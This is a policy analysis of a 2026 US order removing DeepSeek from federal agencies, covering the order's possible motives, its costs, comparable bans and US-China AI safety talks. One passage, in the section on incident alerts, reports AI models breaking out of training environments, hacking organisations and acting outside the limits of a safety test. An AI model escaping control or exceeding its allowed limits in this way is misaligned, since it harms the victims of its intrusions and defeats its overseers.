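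Which model is cheaper depends on how it is used, because the two companies charge differently for reading and writing. Suppose an agency gives a model a billion tokens of documents and receives 200 million tokens of answers. At the prices CAISI listed, V4 Pro would cost about $2,440 and GPT-5.4 mini $1,650. If the agency sent the same documents repeatedly and paid the discounted rate for all of them, V4 Pro would cost about $710 and GPT-5.4 mini $975. These figures assume both models write answers of the same length, which they may not. A top American model would cost far more, but it would also be better.

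The OpenRouter figures that Zhang cites, 30 to 46 per cent of American companies' weekly tokens, cover all Chinese models and only companies, so they do not show how much government agencies use DeepSeek. OpenRouter also attracts developers who switch between models to find a better price, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run DeepSeek on their own machines.

Token share also overstates a cheap model's share of spending. If a company sends 40 per cent of its tokens to a model that costs a tenth as much per token as its others, that model accounts for only about 6 per cent of the bill. The figures are still good evidence that many American developers find Chinese models useful. The general public in the West seems less interested. Christakis and Raj describe DeepSeek's market share there as low and attribute that to pressure from regulators.

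The ban could therefore raise costs, most likely for contractors that had built DeepSeek into their products and now have to find it, replace it and test the replacement. Costs for the government as a whole would rise substantially only if DeepSeek were used much more heavily than anyone has documented.

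## Was the ban about security or about keeping the American lead?

Security explains most of the DeepSeek order better than competition does. It explains why the order applies only to government systems, and why countries with no AI lead to protect have imposed similar restrictions. Competition may help explain why the order also covers copies of DeepSeek's models that never connect to the company's servers. American officials openly say they want to dominate AI, but no public document links that goal to Mullin's decision.

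One explanation for the ban is that officials wanted to keep government data and systems away from a company subject to Chinese law. Another is that they wanted American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones and used security as a respectable reason.

| Feature of the policy | If officials wanted security | If officials wanted to keep the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to stop using DeepSeek | Government and its suppliers | As many American businesses as possible |
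| When the public hears of it | Makes little difference | Quickly, to put companies off |
| Which Chinese companies come first | Those most likely to receive government data | Those taking the most business from American companies |
| Copies running on isolated machines | Permitted, perhaps with safeguards | Banned |
| Governments with no leading AI companies | Impose similar restrictions | Have no particular reason to |

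The security language in the DHS notice is very weak evidence of the motive for the ban, because officials would have used it whether they wanted to protect security or keep the American lead.

### Dominance as a stated goal

Washington has itself stated the goal that Beijing attributes to it. Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In the AI Action Plan that July, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The White House's proposals to Congress in March 2026 included a heading about "ensuring American AI dominance".

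These documents make a competitive motive believable, but they would exist whatever Mullin's reasons were. They mostly propose building up the American industry through more data centres, fewer regulations and more exports. Cai Cuihong, whose article on digital hegemony appeared in *Qiushi*, considers exports the new element. In Guancha.cn's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai said that the Biden administration focused on controlling what China needs to build advanced AI, while Trump's second administration also wants the rest of the world to adopt American chips, models and standards. Removing DeepSeek from federal offices does little for that aim unless other governments do the same.

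### A suspicious week in July

The timing looks worse for Washington. On 20 July 2026, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) described a renewed effort inside the administration, on cybersecurity grounds. Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation on 21 July, and Mullin signed the DeepSeek order on 24 July.

The effort revived an earlier one that had failed. In the summer of 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, according to an Axios report that Global Times summarised. Officials who feared the rules would stifle innovation blocked them. By July 2026 some of the influential people in that debate had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, while the security hawks had become louder.

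Even so, Kimi K3 probably did not prompt the DeepSeek order. Under the 2018 Act, a company named in a Federal Acquisition Security Council recommendation has 30 days to object before the official decides. Unless DeepSeek replied unusually fast, the council must have notified it by about 24 June, some three weeks before Kimi K3 came out. The alarm in July could still have led Mullin to sign sooner.

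The delay in publishing the order also counts against the competition explanation. The order couldn't scare American companies away from Chinese AI until they knew about it, and the public didn't know for 87 days. Officials may have had a separate reason for disclosing it in October, but if their main purpose had been deterrence, they would have had reason to publish it much sooner.

The Global Times editorial quoted a Trump adviser, still unidentified, who opposed protection from competition. The adviser may be Krishnan, but David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, fits the English wording better because he accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to obtain regulation that would hurt start-ups. The editorial gives too little detail to be sure. If the remark is genuine, it is further evidence that people close to Trump disagreed about shielding American companies, which makes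 it harder to believe that a single wish to preserve hegemony drove US policy.

### Why only DeepSeek?

If the aim was to protect American companies, banning only DeepSeek was an odd choice. Moonshot had made the model that was worrying Washington that month, and Airbnb was using models from Alibaba. The order doesn't stop an agency from using Moonshot's or Alibaba's products.

Security doesn't fully explain the choice either. Chinese law gives the state the same access to Moonshot's and Alibaba's servers as to DeepSeek's, and the September advisory on distillation accused five other companies alongside DeepSeek.

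The procedure probably explains the ban better than either motive does. The council acts on particular suppliers and needs evidence about each one, and there was more public evidence about DeepSeek than about any other. The sources in the order's footnotes include DeepSeek's own privacy policy, a study of its iPhone app by the security company NowSecure and a report by a House select committee, according to Bot Mutiny. The council's membership matters too. According to a rule published on GovInfo, the government's document site, the White House budget office chairs the council, and the other members are the agency that runs federal purchasing, Homeland Security, the intelligence director's office, Justice, Defense and Commerce. Only Commerce has promoting American industry as one of its main jobs, and Bessent's Treasury isn't a member.

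The next orders would be better evidence of the motive than this one. A council worried about data should next target the Chinese apps that federal staff are most likely to use. If it instead targeted the developers whose model weights American businesses download most, and ignored apps that send data to China, the competition explanation would look much stronger.

### Kaspersky and other companies' products

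The best evidence for a competitive motive is still the clause on third-party products, because it forces agencies to remove American software that sends no data to DeepSeek. But the earlier ban on Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, weakens that inference. When DHS told agencies to remove Kaspersky software in September 2017, it exempted Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Three months later Congress banned that code too, by covering anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part", and hardly anyone would say it did so to protect an American lead in antivirus software.

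So a broad clause can come from an ordinary wish to leave no loopholes. But antivirus software containing Kaspersky's code might keep receiving updates from Moscow and sending files back, while downloaded DeepSeek weights do neither. DHS therefore has a weaker technical reason for broad wording now than lawmakers had in 2017.

The Kaspersky case also shows that officials may know things they have not published, which is relevant to the complaint that DHS has published no proof of harm. In September 2017 a critic could have made the same complaint about Kaspersky. Three weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Russian hackers had used the company's software to locate secret files on a National Security Agency worker's home computer. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy. Nothing comparable about DeepSeek has become public since Mullin signed the order, and perhaps nothing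 will. The order did come with more explanation than an earlier one under the 2018 Act, in which, according to LexBlog, the intelligence director gave no reason for excluding Acronis.

In 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States, which supports the Chinese side. *Science and Technology Daily* was right that a limit on government purchasing can grow into a general ban, though in Kaspersky's case this took nearly seven years.

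### Governments with no lead to defend

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release, about a year and a half before Mullin did.

| Government | Date (2025) | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| India's finance ministry | 29 January | Told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices |
| Taiwan | 31 January | Told government agencies not to use DeepSeek, and confirmed the ban on 3 February |
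| Australia | 4 February | Ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services |
| South Korea | February | Foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on government computers |
| Czech Republic | 9 July | Banned DeepSeek's products in public administration |

The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) attributes the South Korean ministries' decision to worries about data collection and leaks. None of the five countries had an AI lead to preserve, so wanting to keep one does not explain their decisions.

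Most of these governments are close to Washington and may have followed its lead, and Taiwan and Australia have their own disputes with Beijing. But these governments acted before the United States had a government-wide rule to copy, and India's finance ministry treated an American product exactly as it treated the Chinese one.

Members of Congress had a similar idea. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a bill on 7 February 2025 to keep DeepSeek off government devices. A government-only ban had therefore been proposed 17 months before Kimi K3 appeared.

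These foreign decisions justify only part of the DeepSeek order. Most dealt with the app and the hosted service. The Czech cyber security agency also exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. *Science and Technology Daily* accused DHS of ignoring roughly this distinction, and the Czech exemption shows that a government worried about security can make it.

### The report from the House

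Republicans in Congress openly mix the two motives. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want, and that China gives its models away to make other countries dependent on them. The first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative".

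The House Select Committee on China put it more crudely in the full title of its *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted".

The two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are worried about more than data going to China. Airbnb runs its customised Alibaba models on American infrastructure, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The chairmen treat both Airbnb and DoorDash as a warning, although neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

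The chairmen base the warning on Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone carriers bought the two companies' equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to provide about $5 billion to replace it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen expect removing Chinese AI to take years and cost billions too. If they are right, cheap Chinese models could drive out American ones and leave the government with no safe supplier. Protecting American developers would then also protect security.

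That is a serious argument, but it has no obvious limit. It would justify excluding any foreign product good enough for Americans to depend on, and the case would grow stronger as the product improved. A Chinese reader could fairly say this penalises success.

Other documents from Congress combine the motives in the same way. In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) moved in two sentences from national security risks to the "large-scale theft" of American AI through distillation. In July, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) listed "economic security" beside national security and cybersecurity. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) quotes the chairmen conceding that Chinese models can offer competitive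 capabilities at lower cost. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, two senior House Republicans also urged Trump to support low-cost American models, citing economic security.

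These texts are good evidence that influential Republicans want to limit Chinese competition. They are much weaker evidence of the motive for the DeepSeek order, because Mullin answers to Trump, not the House, and signed the order four months before the joint report. The clearest link is a footnote in the order citing a House select committee report, probably the April 2025 report on DeepSeek from Moolenaar's committee. But DHS can cite that report for facts about DeepSeek without sharing the committee's views on trade.

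### China's own rules

China's restrictions on foreign technology are broader than the DeepSeek order. Americans can still download DeepSeek's app at home, but nobody in Shanghai can legally sign up for ChatGPT in the ordinary way. Chinese censors block it, and OpenAI doesn't offer it in China. Since August 2023, companies that provide generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and security, and regulators can have foreign services blocked for breaking them.

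Beijing's rules for its own offices are closer to what DHS did. In 2014 a government purchasing centre barred Windows 8 from new official computers, and Kaspersky and the American company Symantec were no longer on a list of approved antivirus suppliers. Under purchasing guidance from December 2023, government offices were to choose processors and operating systems that a state testing centre had certified as "safe and reliable". The centre's first list contained only Chinese products.

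Other rules are plainly economic. Since January 2026, Chinese government buyers have discounted bids for goods made in China by 20 per cent when comparing prices. A Chinese-made product priced at 110 counts as 88 and beats an imported one at 100, although the buyer still pays 110.

On 16 October 2026, three days before DHS disclosed its order, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, by the Singapore outlet AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The two measures differ in kind, because export controls keep technology in and the DeepSeek order keeps it out. But both governments treat advanced AI as a security matter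 before anyone has shown a particular harm.

China's usual answer is that its rules apply to everyone. It gave that answer most fully in May 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The regulator said Micron's products had serious security problems but published no technical evidence. It added that foreign companies were welcome if they obeyed Chinese law, and the Foreign Ministry said the review was not aimed at any particular country. In October 2026, neither ministry's reported statement on DeepSeek addressed the comparison with China's own practice.

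The answer is weak where an open rule leads to a list with only Chinese names on it. China has a better answer. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, released documents showing that the agency collected data through American technology companies. Beijing could therefore point to published evidence of the danger it feared from American products, while Washington has no published evidence that the Chinese state has taken American data through DeepSeek.

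Still, the *Global Times* must apply its rule to China too. If banning a successful foreign company without publishing proof shows fear of that company, the Micron decision shows that Beijing feared American chips. The charge against Washington may still be true, but China's conduct shows that such bans are common among governments that distrust each other, even though China says it will never seek hegemony.

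### Will American companies drop Chinese models?

Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) thought the order might influence software companies and cloud providers outside government. Cai had warned in August, when the order was still secret, that procurement limits, security advisories and legal liability could put companies off without a general ban. The advisory on distillation followed in September and the DeepSeek order became public in October, so she was right about the tools, though officials interested only in security would have used the same ones.

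The effect could be strong even on a company that does little government work. Suppose a software maker earns $5 million a year from federal agencies and saves $1 million a year by using DeepSeek, and that keeping a second version without DeepSeek for the government would cost $2 million. The company would do best to drop DeepSeek for all its customers, including those the order doesn't cover.

Uncertainty would have the same effect. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) notes that gateway services, which pass a customer's requests to many different models, might use DeepSeek without the customer intending it. A cautious contractor may decide that avoiding DeepSeek altogether is easier than proving where each request went.

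Earlier restrictions had little visible effect on private demand. DeepSeek's share of tokens on OpenRouter doubled from about 9 per cent in January 2026 to 18 per cent in June, according to Beijing Review, although many American agencies had already barred it from their own devices. Those bans did not generally cover contractors' products, so the DeepSeek order may have a larger effect.

The alternatives companies chose would also matter. If they moved from DeepSeek to Alibaba or Moonshot, the order would have hurt one Chinese company without helping American ones. Even a large chilling effect would not prove that officials wanted it, since they could have foreseen the harm to DeepSeek's other business and not minded.

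### What could separate the motives

The decision passed through many hands, so the motives were probably mixed. An intelligence official may have worried about prompts reaching Hangzhou while someone at Commerce welcomed the removal of a competitor. Both governments also define security broadly enough to include economic strength. Trump called technological dominance a security imperative, and Xi Jinping's "holistic" view of national security, which he set out in 2014, includes the economy and technology. The foreign examples suggest that DHS would probably have banned the app and hosted service even if DeepSeek had posed no commercial threat. The public evidence is too thin to say whether it would also have banned local copies.

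The council's recommendation could help resolve much of this, since it should show when the case began, who referred DeepSeek to the council, and whether anyone proposed exempting isolated copies. Comments from Commerce or the White House on drafts of the third-party clause would be even better evidence, particularly if they mentioned sales or market share.

A court case could make some of that public. The 2018 Act lets a company challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of being notified, and the government must then give the judges the information the official relied on. If DeepSeek's 60 days began only with the public notice of 19 October, they end on 18 December 2026. Judges can read classified evidence in private, so the public might see only part of the record.

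CISA's answers to agencies that ask for exceptions would be a simpler test. If an agency asked to keep a DeepSeek model on a machine with no internet connection, for work that involves no secrets and no computer code, the data risks wouldn't apply and the other risks would be small. If CISA approves such requests, it is treating the order as a security measure, but if it refuses them all without a technical reason, the Chinese explanation becomes considerably more plausible.

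## What happened to US–China work on AI safety around the ban?

The US and China kept talking after the DeepSeek order became public. Trump and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue in late September, about three weeks before DHS disclosed the order, and they met again in Shenzhen a month after the disclosure. They had also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it. It is unclear whether officials held the round of AI talks they had promised for November.

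| Meeting in 2026 | Who took part | Agreed on AI | Only proposed, or still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Trump and Xi | Possibly better communication about AI risks | Which promises on AI date from May |
| New York, 20 September | Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer | No agreement reported | The US plan for incident alerts |
| Washington, late September | Trump and Xi | An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
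| Shenzhen, 19 November | Trump and Xi | No new measure in Xinhua's account | More cooperation on AI, and perhaps "minimum guardrails" |

### The agreements of May and September

It is unclear what the May summit settled on AI. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) lists the results of the May and September meetings together, including new bodies for trade and investment, tariff cuts, a longer trade truce and better communication about AI risks. Ng does not say which meeting produced the promise on AI.

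On 24 July, the date on Mullin's order, a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether a vice-minister's visit to the United States would advance cooperation on AI. According to the news portal Sina, the spokesperson, Lin Jian, said China had already put out a statement on the trip. Journalists did not learn of Mullin's order until nearly three months later.

By September, the officials who negotiate tariffs were also discussing AI risk. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on economic talks in New York. MOFCOM described what seems to be the same meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Tao. It helps that these officials have the presidents' attention, but they could also be tempted to make concessions on one subject in return for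 gains on the other. The Carnegie Endowment had warned against exchanging chips for safety commitments.

Trump and Xi announced the dialogue at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' descriptions, which differ slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "in November". Since both governments referred to the *next* exchange, they apparently counted New York as the first.

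Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not adopt it. Both governments probably mean AI in general, but the difference could matter, because a channel limited to superintelligence in the usual sense would miss most of what can go wrong with present models.

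CBS News found no major breakthrough at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Because he gave keeping the lead as his reason, the remark supports the Chinese charge about US motives better than anything in the DHS notice does. But he was talking about safety rules, not DeepSeek.

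Two days after the visit, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep talking to Washington through the intergovernmental AI dialogue, Xinhua reported. Guo also called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, which Washington has not accepted.

Beijing may have known about the DeepSeek case throughout these talks. DeepSeek had probably heard from the council by late June, but there is no public evidence of whether it told the Chinese government. If it did, Beijing agreed to the dialogue anyway. Otherwise, the order could not have affected Chinese negotiators until 19 October.

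### What an incident alert would involve

The incidents that worried both governments had already begun. In July a swarm of OpenAI's models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Dylan Welch recounts these cases in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) and adds that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the intended limits of a safety test.

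If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's network, the hospital would see an attack from China, and American officials might suspect the Chinese state. With an alert system, the company would report the escape to its own government, which would tell Washington what had happened and which machines were involved. Officials could then help the hospital and would have less reason to retaliate. Bessent described the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

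The presidents agreed on the channel in September, but most of the details needed to make it work are still undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Chan Ho-Him (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*, describes the system as covering incidents related to national security. That could be a narrow or very wide category, given how broadly both governments use the term "national security".

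Chinese specialists had asked for these details before the summit. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, wanted the two sides to name the departments responsible and say which incidents require notification, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Zhou Bo, at the same centre, asked for clear conditions for making contact. Without a threshold, each government could decide after the fact that an embarrassing incident had been too small to report.

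At an event in Washington on 6 October, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an easier start called "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would begin with limited information, some of it already public, and share more over time. This would avoid a long negotiation over what each must disclose, but it would do little at first because governments don't need a special channel to discuss public information.

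Besides alerts, Bessent wanted the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of them. On 10 November he said he expected this to happen, whereas he described the alert channel as already agreed.

### Unofficial talks

Brookings and the Tsinghua centre have run unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. Sun and Zhou both work at the centre, so their public suggestions came from an institution that had discussed such problems with Americans for seven years. Participants in unofficial talks can try out ideas that officials are not ready to propose, but cannot commit either government. Chan told the Brookings audience that an official dialogue matters partly because it gives Chinese participants permission from the top to engage.

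Other public contacts continued. On 20 October, the day after the disclosure, Stephen Orlins, who heads the National Committee on US–China Relations, spoke at a conference in Shanghai. Beijing Review reports that he welcomed the presidents' AI dialogue and hoped outside experts would take part. He also asked for clearer limits on what counts as national security, though he was talking mainly about green technology. The article does not mention the DeepSeek order.

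### From the disclosure to Shenzhen

American agencies began passing the order on. The Energy Department issued a notice about it on 27 October, according to Tao.

It is unclear whether MOFCOM took the "necessary measures" it had threatened over the order. China published its proposed export controls on AI three days before the order was disclosed, so they could have been a response only if Beijing already knew about it. Chan Ho-Him's report mentions the proposal alongside the ban, which could make it look like retaliation.

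MOFCOM's other business with Washington went on as planned. The Board of Trade, a joint body for managing tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Ng reports, the ministry announced plans for a working group on farm trade. This suggests the ministry had not decided to let the DeepSeek order disrupt the relationship, though it could still punish an American company.

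By then, newer disputes had become more prominent than the order. Washington tightened its export restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the summit. On 15 November, the United States and its partners signed a declaration in San Francisco under Pax Silica, an American initiative to build AI supply chains among friendly countries.

The next day a reporter asked Mao Ning whether an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, apparently the same one, would affect the presidents' meeting. Mao said nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles in AI, Yicai reported. About the meeting, she said only that the two sides were in contact.

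Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

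Xinhua does not mention DeepSeek. Someone may still have raised the order, since Beijing, as host, chose what to publish and wanted the meeting to look successful. But the Chinese government did not use its main public account of the summit to press for the order's withdrawal, which MOFCOM had demanded a month earlier.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed at the meeting to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. It also reports Trump saying that they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xinhua does not report any agreement on guardrails, though Beijing would have had strong reason to publicise one, since Xi had just asked for AI to stay under human control. The agreement is best treated as unconfirmed until a government text appears.

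At the wider APEC meeting, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position is consistent with wanting an alert channel with China, which would oblige the two governments to talk but would not limit what American companies build. His opposition leaves much less room for the UN-centred system that Guo had described.

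As APEC host, China announced new cooperation bodies for digital technology, cross-border data, clean energy and small businesses, none of them specifically about AI safety. Writing in The Paper on 2 December, the Fudan University scholar Zhao Minghao connects them with the rise of AI.

The main uncertainty is still the promised November exchange between officials. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the White House might count the presidents' conversation as the exchange due "by November". Chan and Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, had hoped for something more regular. Sheehan said at the Brookings event that a good result would be a structured, continuing dialogue, with some way to discuss fast-moving incidents that cross borders. A brief conversation between the presidents would not meet that standard.

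### Rivalry and cooperation in one story

The *Global Times* covered both the ban and cooperation in its 5 November report from the World Internet Conference, an annual event in Wuzhen, eastern China. After reporting Debora Comparin's call for cooperation, Tao writes that Washington had ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek "just days before the summit". DHS had disclosed the order two weeks before the conference's exhibition opened in early November, and Mullin had issued it more than three months before. Writing "just days" makes the order look like a rebuff to the conference.

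Tao then moves to the exhibition hall, where Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft had stands beside Chinese companies, and asks why firms on both sides would still want to work together. One reason is price. Tao reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.96 per million output tokens, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, about five times as much. Another reason is that each side has something to sell. Qualcomm and Huawei had announced a patent agreement in October, and the Chinese company Zhipu said Amazon's cloud service made one of its models generally available the same month.

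The article is much calmer than the editorial of 20 October. Tao makes no claim about American motives and does not use the word "hegemony". One of the Chinese experts, Chen Jing, lists foundation models among America's advantages, two weeks after the editorial claimed DeepSeek was ahead.

But "cooperation" means something different here from what Bessent or Rubin meant. Most of Tao's examples are commercial, such as American companies selling Chinese models or licensing Chinese patents. Comparin's proposal for common technical rules to let AI agents from different companies work together safely comes closer to AI safety. The official dialogue gets a short passage near the end. A reader could easily conclude that buying Chinese AI and preventing AI accidents are the same project, and that anyone who restricts those purchases is obstructing safety work.

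*China Daily* had covered AI competition and shared AI risks together before the ban was public. Its report on the Brookings event described the proposals for incident alerts and also cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from about 9 per cent in May. It presented the narrowing gap as background to the talks and made no accusations. Sun, writing in the same newspaper in September, had explicitly separated the two subjects, listing chips, computing power, models and export controls under competition, and AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents under shared risks.

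### How Americans drew the line

Bessent made nearly the same distinction as Sun. In his November speech, he called for safety exchanges with China but warned Americans to "harbor no illusions about the differences" with it. On trade, he wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple". Restrictions like the DeepSeek order fit that policy, although Reuters does not report him mentioning the order.

At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both countries to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). He wanted more cooperation in several areas, including technology. Bessent's offer was narrower, and a Chinese official could reasonably see it as an invitation to discuss only the risks Washington chose.

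Trump separated the subjects less carefully. In a social media post before the September summit he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Welch reports that Trump considered his own leadership and regulatory authority enough protection against the dangers. If winning is all that matters, an alert system is worth having only if it doesn't slow the winner down, which is consistent with what Trump accepted in September.

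In Congress, Garbarino and Moolenaar published their report on Chinese open-weight models the day after the presidents met, so a Chinese negotiator could not rely on a friendly summit to stop further restrictions. Because Congress is a separate branch of government, the timing does not show that the administration was saying one thing in Shenzhen and another at home.

Analysts mostly expected the two countries to compete and talk at the same time. Sheehan described the best near-term result as less than cooperation but more than "unbridled competition". James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. He thought common standards and guidelines were more realistic. Welch, writing before the summit, had low expectations but still wanted both governments to build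 channels they might need later.

### Did the commentary have any effect?

The known reprints of the *Global Times* editorial appeared on two Chinese platforms, People's Daily Online and ifeng, and ifeng's readers would already have had access to similar coverage. Sputnik, a foreign outlet, carried the hegemony charge in September, but the order was not yet public.

The official phrase about overstretching national security spread further. Chan Ho-Him, with the Associated Press, quoted Mao in a report that *Fortune* published. The headline attributed the phrase to DeepSeek, which had not responded to a request for comment. The report does not quote the editorial, but this is weak evidence about foreign interest in it, because the editorial may not have been out yet when *Fortune* published the story at 9:16 a.m. in New York (9:16 p.m. in Beijing).

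Chinese officials did not clearly echo the editorial either. MOFCOM and the *Global Times* both complained that the order went against what the presidents had agreed, but they did so on the same evening, so neither necessarily copied the other. Mao's criticism of closed circles in November resembles the editorial's contrast between openness and containment, but Chinese officials have complained about "small circles" for years, so the idea need not have come from the editorial. Xi's remarks at the summit, as reported by Xinhua, include nothing that was distinctive to the editorial.

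Reprints and quotations can show where a text appeared. To find out whether it persuaded anyone, a researcher would have to survey readers before and after they saw it, or compare them with similar people who had not seen it. Page views and reposts would at least show how many people might have read it. The known reprints include none of this data, so they give no basis for saying that the editorial changed Chinese or foreign opinion.

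It would be difficult to separate the editorial's effect from the ban's, even with a good poll, because the two became public a day apart. If trust in Washington fell among Chinese readers that week, they could have been reacting to news of the ban rather than to the editorial. The cause of some other effects is easier to identify. An American agency that removes DeepSeek is obeying DHS, and a contractor that drops it is protecting its federal sales. Neither decision depends on the editorial. The editorial could plausibly matter more to people the order does not bind, such as developers in other countries choosing between Chinese and American models.

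September is a rough comparison, because the *Global Times* accused Washington of preserving its hegemony that month, when there was no public DeepSeek order. Sputnik republished the article on 24 September, while Xi was in the United States, and within two days the presidents had agreed on the AI dialogue. The accusation did not prevent an agreement that both leaders wanted, though one case cannot show that such language never does harm.

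Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics in Washington as tests of the détente. If the November exchange were delayed, any of these would be a more likely cause than the newspaper commentary, and the chip curbs would be a more likely cause than the DeepSeek order.
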